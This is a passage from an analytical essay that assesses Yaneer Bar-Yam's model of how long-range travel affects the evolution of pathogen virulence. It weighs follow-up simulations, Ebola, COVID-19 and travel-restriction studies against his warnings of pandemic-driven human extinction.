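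The paper also describes how restraint can return. The researchers divided the hosts among several grids and let individuals occasionally jump between them. Where hosts moved too much locally, some grids fell into the runaway state and lost their pathogen. Others kept their waves, and their strains recolonised the empty grids. Over time, the restrained state spread through the whole system. This works only if runaway strains burn out before they take over everywhere, and they last longer in larger populations. Their estimated lifetime grew roughly as the grid's side length to the power 2.6, so doubling the side made them last about six times as long.

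### Uneven connections

Rauch and Bar-Yam gave every site the same chance of a long-range link, but real populations differ greatly in how much traffic they receive. In *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* (2024), Sato, Dieckmann and Sasaki found that such differences raise virulence even when the average amount of movement stays the same. They simulated 20 connected populations with a trade-off between virulence and transmission. Varying the movement rates between them by about 10% around the average raised the evolved virulence by 19.1%. Similar variation in birth rates, the number of hosts each place could support, or how quickly immunity faded raised it by at least 10.5%.

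Virulence rises because places with more susceptible hosts favour more virulent strains and also contribute more to the pathogen's future generations. Places that favour milder strains contribute too little to cancel this effect. When the variation between places is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the rise in virulence. As in the model by Wild and colleagues, virulence still settles at a finite level. Sato and colleagues therefore add a reason to expect deadlier pathogens in a connected world, but not a collapse.

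The pattern of connections between patches can change whether more dispersal raises or lowers virulence. Deshpande, Dakos and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape structure as a driver of eco-evolution in host–parasite systems*, simulated 100 patches linked either in well-connected clusters, like places on land, or in branches, like a river, where many patches have only one neighbour. In their model, virulence reduces the host's fertility rather than killing it. In the land-like networks, virulence rose with dispersal and then levelled off. In the river-like networks, it peaked at intermediate dispersal, at a higher level than in the land-like networks.

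Deshpande and colleagues then shuffled the pathogens among infected hosts across the whole landscape, leaving the number of infections in each patch unchanged. Virulence rose to its maximum in both kinds of network. As in the swapping test by Stacey and colleagues, low virulence did not last once a strain's descendants no longer lived near one another. The predicted difference between rivers and land remains untested, since most of the data on how parasites affect host fertility come from land.

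## Does the model show that a connected civilization is at risk of catastrophe?

Bar-Yam's warnings have become more alarming over time. In 2006, Rauch and Bar-Yam warned of "large pandemics" unless people limited long-distance travel or its effects. In his 2016 essay, Bar-Yam wrote that civilization "may be approaching" the threshold beyond which, by his account, every host dies. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb wrote in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (2020), a note on the new coronavirus, that "we are close to a transition" to certain extinction. In an interview with Cécile Philippe (*COVID-19*, 2022), Bar-Yam said that "we will certainly go extinct", and soon, unless people stop such outbreaks.

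All three statements refer to the 2006 simulations, and none adds a measurement of how far the real world is from the threshold. The essay states that this distance is unknown and that the analysis leaves out how people respond to epidemics. The model therefore doesn't justify the change from "may be approaching" to "close".

### Why Bar-Yam trusts a simple model

Bar-Yam has a general reason for thinking simple models can be enough, even though a grid of hosts that never recover seems a poor stand-in for humanity. In *From Big Data To Important Information*, Bar-Yam (2016) argues that much of science relies on averages, which work only when the parts of a system vary independently. Population genetics, for example, often treats each gene as if it appeared alongside a random sample of all the others. If organisms mostly breed near where they were born, neighbours come to resemble each other,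 and the average doesn't describe the surroundings of any of them.

He illustrates this with Richard Dawkins's analogy of rowers. Crews whose members share a language win more races, and the winners multiply. If a coach draws every crew at random from a pool in which English speakers slightly outnumber German speakers, the English speakers are more often in winning crews and eventually replace the German speakers. If the coach instead takes crews from the front of a line and sends the winners to the back, neighbours in the line come to share a language, and both languages last much longer.

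Pandemics are one application of Bar-Yam's model. Travel makes a population arranged in a line mix randomly again, so aggressive strains stop dying out locally and take over. More travel also makes calculations that average over the whole population more accurate. The danger is relying on experience from a time when distance still kept such strains in check.

Bar-Yam also appeals to universality, a discovery from physics. The atoms in water and magnets have little in common, but near certain critical points both materials follow the same mathematical law because only a few "relevant" details affect behaviour at large scales. If the same is true of pandemics, a model can omit hospitals and airports and still predict the outcome correctly.

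But someone has to show which details are irrelevant. In the 2018 model of hosts that recover, restraint also broke down at a threshold, yet the population ended up healthy and free of the pathogen. Whether the breakdown is a catastrophe therefore depends on whether hosts recover, so recovery is relevant by Bar-Yam's own standard. In his paper, Bar-Yam also applies universality to ethnic violence, and there he tests the theory against data from the former Yugoslavia, where the predicted trouble spots matched the sites of major fighting with a correlation of about 90%. He offers no such check for pandemics, and refers to their "increasing prevalence" without giving figures.

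### Evolution and escape

Bar-Yam's warnings combine two arguments about travel. The first is that long-range links allow aggressive strains, over many generations, to replace the slower ones that would otherwise outlast them. The second is that travel lets a pathogen that would have died out in a remote place reach a city or an airport and spread before anyone stops it. Such an escape requires no mutation and can happen within a day, while evolution may take far longer. Rauch and Bar-Yam followed their simulated populations for up to 100,000 generations, which is nearly 1,400 years for a disease that passes from one person to the next every five days, although a population can collapse much sooner.

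Bar-Yam joins the two arguments in one sentence of the essay, describing his evolutionary model as "really about which pathogens will be found" once a system is highly connected. This is partly justified, because a disease that kills too fast to persist in one village can persist if it keeps reaching new ones, just as an aggressive strain does on the grid. But the simulated collapse happens only after aggressive strains have displaced the slower ones everywhere. A disease that escapes from a forest does not have to displace anything, and the damage it does depends on how it spreads and how people react.

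Ebola is Bar-Yam's main example. The 2006 paper mentioned it as a risk, and he later wrote that only isolation had kept it away from the rest of the world. In 2014 it devastated three West African countries, which surprised many who had judged it by its history. The outbreak supports the argument about escape, but it isn't evidence that travel had bred a more aggressive virus, and Bar-Yam doesn't claim that it had.

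Few cases occurred outside the region, and Bar-Yam suggests that this may be because many airlines cancelled or reduced their flights. The infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja, in *Chapter 1* of a planned book on extinction and disease, recalls telling reporters at the time that Ebola was "not that contagious" and would not spread easily in industrialized countries. Both explanations could be right, and the 2014 epidemic alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

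A more recent epidemic provides a little more evidence. In May 2026, Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, after travel from that country. Kenya had nine confirmed cases and one death by 20 October, according to the tracking page *Ebola Bundibugyo 2026* (2026). The later Kenyan patients were contacts of the first imported patient and were already in quarantine, and the health ministry reported no wider spread.

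So the virus escaped, as Bar-Yam's argument predicts, and contact tracing appears to have contained it in Kenya. The effect of travel limits is harder to judge. Uganda's border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still closed to ordinary movement in October. WHO had advised other countries against such closures, saying they have "no basis in science", in a passage quoted by Neil Pakenham-Walsh, coordinator of a global health information network.

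### The coronavirus note

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published their note on 26 January 2020, when many countries had already detected cases. They called for limits on movement early in an outbreak, while the pathogen's properties are still uncertain. They argued that early estimates tend to be too low because historical rates of spread come from a less connected world and deaths lag behind cases. Superspreaders, the few people who infect many others, also distort the average number of new infections per case.

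Suppose one infected person in 100 infects 100 others, and everyone else infects one. The true average is about two, but a sample of 20 cases has an 82% chance of containing no superspreader. The estimate is then exactly one, and the outbreak looks as if it isn't growing.

Other biases make an outbreak look worse than it is. Mild infections often go undetected, which raises the apparent death rate, and outbreaks that attract attention early are more likely to have begun with an unusually large cluster. The note mentions neither bias, so it overstates its case when it treats almost all uncertainty as a reason to expect a worse outcome.

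Norman and colleagues also argue from the risk of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. If each pandemic carries a 1% chance of extinction, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. They conclude that societies should not weigh such risks by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a favourable average outcome is no help if humanity goes extinct.

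The arithmetic is correct, but eventual extinction is certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If better vaccines and surveillance halved the risk after each pandemic, starting from 1%, the chance of surviving every pandemic would be about 98%. The argument also depends on an initial risk above zero, which the 2006 model can't establish for human disease. The model also doesn't show that limiting movement would reduce the risk by much.

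Early limits have a simpler justification that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. If infections double every four days, waiting a week more than triples them, while a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. That is often reason enough to act when little is known about a disease.

COVID-19 supported much of this practical advice. The virus spread worldwide within weeks, people without symptoms passed it on, and contact tracing broke down in many countries. Bar-Yam told Philippe that New Zealand and Australia, which used strict early lockdowns to eliminate the virus, had fared better for two years in deaths, economic activity and freedom of movement. But both countries could control their borders unusually well, and partial measures achieved less elsewhere. Adalja lists "ineffectual travel bans" among the failures of the early American response.

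The pandemic did not support the note's statement about extinction. Adalja puts the fatality rate below 1%, which still resulted in more than a million deaths in the United States.

More contagious variants of the COVID-19 virus did evolve, but the model would lead us to expect them even on a plain grid, without long-range links. In the simulations by Rauch and colleagues, aggressive strains did well at first on such a grid and fell behind the stable type only after about 200 generations. At five days per infection, the first two years of COVID-19 amount to about 150 generations. The rise of these variants therefore can't be used to test Bar-Yam's argument that air travel removes an evolutionary restraint that distance would otherwise impose.

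### Would less travel save lives?

The evolutionary argument implies a different policy from the note's. If the danger comes from the number of long-range links over many generations, closing borders for a few months would do little to reduce it, and people would have to travel less in normal times too. Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, tested whether permanent limits on travel would have reduced the harm from past pandemics.

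In their model, an epidemic grows exponentially abroad until an infected traveller brings it home. Cutting travel by a fraction q delays its arrival by about −ln(1 − q)/b days, where b is the daily growth rate. With b = 0.18, a plausible value for influenza, halving travel delays arrival by 3.9 days and a 90% cut delays it by 12.8. Each further tenfold cut adds only another 12.8 days, because the number of infected people abroad grows tenfold in that time. Once the disease has arrived, the number of deaths depends mainly on how it spreads within the country.

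Data from the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009 were broadly consistent with this. Where earlier travel had been 50% lower, the disease arrived one to two weeks later, but deaths were not detectably lower. In 1918, later arrival was associated with greater harm in some comparisons.

This is strong evidence against cutting ordinary travel to reduce deaths from a pandemic like these four. It isn't evidence against the note's emergency limits, which Clemens and Ginn set aside. It also doesn't bear on much of the argument about escape, because their data include only diseases that became pandemics.

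The amount of travel can determine whether a small outbreak spreads beyond its source. Suppose a village outbreak infects 20 people before it ends, and each has a 1% chance of travelling to a city while infectious. The chance that at least one does so is 18%, and halving travel cuts it to under 10%. If the outbreak infects 10,000 people, someone will almost certainly carry the disease to a city even if travel is halved.

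Clemens and Ginn also did not test whether travel makes pathogens more aggressive over time. The history of influenza gives that idea little support. The 1918 pandemic killed more than 50 million people before mass air travel existed, while the 2009 strain caused fewer deaths a year than typical seasonal flu, as Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2021) point out in *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments*. But the four flu pandemics from 1918 to 2009 are a small sample, and medicine improved greatly over that period.

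Travel might even protect people. As The Daily Beast's *Stuck on a plane beside a sick person* describes, Robin Thompson, an Oxford epidemiologist, and colleagues published a model in 2019 in which a mild strain is followed by a more dangerous relative. When infection with the mild strain gave strong protection against the dangerous one, frequent travel made a major epidemic of the dangerous strain less likely because it exposed more people to the mild one. When the protection was weak, travel only helped the dangerous strain spread faster. Thompson cites the 1918 pandemic as a possible example, since older adults died at a lower rate than younger ones, perhaps because many had caught the influenza of 1889–90.

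Such protection could not have appeared in Rauch and Bar-Yam's simulations, where every infection ends in death. Their model may therefore exaggerate the danger of travel for diseases that leave survivors with useful immunity. However, Thompson's model used no real travel data. He also agreed that travel "almost certainly" increases the risk from pathogens unlike any seen before, which are the ones that worry Bar-Yam most.

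Thompson's later work with Singer and Bonsall also limits the reassurance. They simulated ten connected regions in which a first pathogen gave partial immunity to a second, more transmissible one, and counted a pandemic only when the second caused epidemics in all ten. Immunity made a pandemic less likely, but the probability still generally rose with travel, though more slowly than without immunity. Whether travel raises or lowers the risk thus seems to depend partly on whether the risk in question is a major epidemic or a disease reaching every region.

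### Could a disease kill everyone?

Killing every human is much harder than causing a global disaster. A disease that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive. Many survivors might then die as food supplies and medicine failed, but extinction would still require the disease or its aftermath to kill everyone, including the most isolated groups and people with natural resistance.

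Adalja says most experts think an infectious disease could not cause human extinction, and he agrees. A pathogen would have to spread efficiently between people, which few microbes can do, and then overcome both the immune system and people's growing ability to invent countermeasures. He knows of one fairly well-established case of disease exterminating a species, the Christmas Island rat, and the cause was a single-celled parasite.

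That rat is an awkward example for someone who doubts that travel is dangerous. The parasite is thought to have arrived around 1900 with black rats on ships, so transport brought a new disease to a population that had nowhere to go. Adalja also remarks that fungal infections are wiping out species of reptiles and amphibians, which suggests that extinction by disease is less rare among animals than his single case implies. Unlike humans, however, these animals could not quarantine themselves or develop a vaccine.

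Bar-Yam replies that past survival proves little near a sharp threshold, because a system can look stable until a few more links destabilize it. This is a fair objection to inferring safety from the historical record alone. But it doesn't address Adalja's point about immunity and countermeasures, which are reasons to doubt that the threshold exists for humans as modeled. Even if past survival is no evidence of safety, Bar-Yam still needs evidence that the threshold is near.

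A pandemic could be catastrophic even if it is unlikely to cause extinction. Adalja himself says COVID-19 showed that a disease with a low fatality rate can overwhelm governments and companies. A pathogen that spread as easily but killed ten times the share of people it infected could do enormous damage to a civilization without coming close to ending the species. Bar-Yam's case for preparing for pandemics is much stronger for this kind of disaster than for extinction.

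### A "transition to fragility"

Bar-Yam told Philippe that he had long ago identified "a transition to fragility in a highly connected world". He compared it to water, which changes gradually as it heats up and then abruptly turns to vapour. He said trends would likewise not show that the world was about to move from local outbreaks to global extinction, and that once the world was vulnerable, some disease would soon appear or evolve to exploit the weakness.

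Bar-Yam also sees pandemics as one of several problems that come with growing complexity, and he doubts that hierarchies can process enough information to manage them. He proposes networks that distribute control, as a brain does among its neurons, and in which people take the roles that suit them best.

Beyond analogy, the model supports this wider claim with one worked example of a system that tolerates more and more connections and then fails, because its links jointly remove a hidden protection, even though each looks harmless on its own.

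But the failure occurs because slower strains lose the places where they can outlast aggressive ones. To apply the result to banks, power grids or supply chains, someone would have to identify what corresponds to the aggressive strain, what distance had been protecting, and why the damage would not stay limited. Bar-Yam does not do this. The simulations also contain no institutions, so they cannot support his preference for networks over hierarchies.

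Bar-Yam's recent public statements mostly concern particular diseases. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, he wrote to WHO on behalf of the World Health Network, which he co-founded, urging precautions that included disinfecting toilets before flushing. *The hantavirus outbreak is the warning the world needs* (Baker and Hanage, 2026) describes how a cruise ship amplified the outbreak and how the virus's long incubation period let infected travellers disperse, which again fits the argument about escape.

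On social media, Bar-Yam (2025) has concentrated on the continuing harm from COVID-19, and in November 2025 he shared a post that put the increase in excess deaths at 2%. He had already told Philippe that infection might cause mass deaths from heart attacks and strokes years later. His model does not cover this danger. On the grid, killing hosts puts a strain at a disadvantage because it removes the next victims while the strain is still spreading. Deaths that occur years after people stop being infectious barely affect a pathogen's spread, so distance would not select against it even without aeroplanes.
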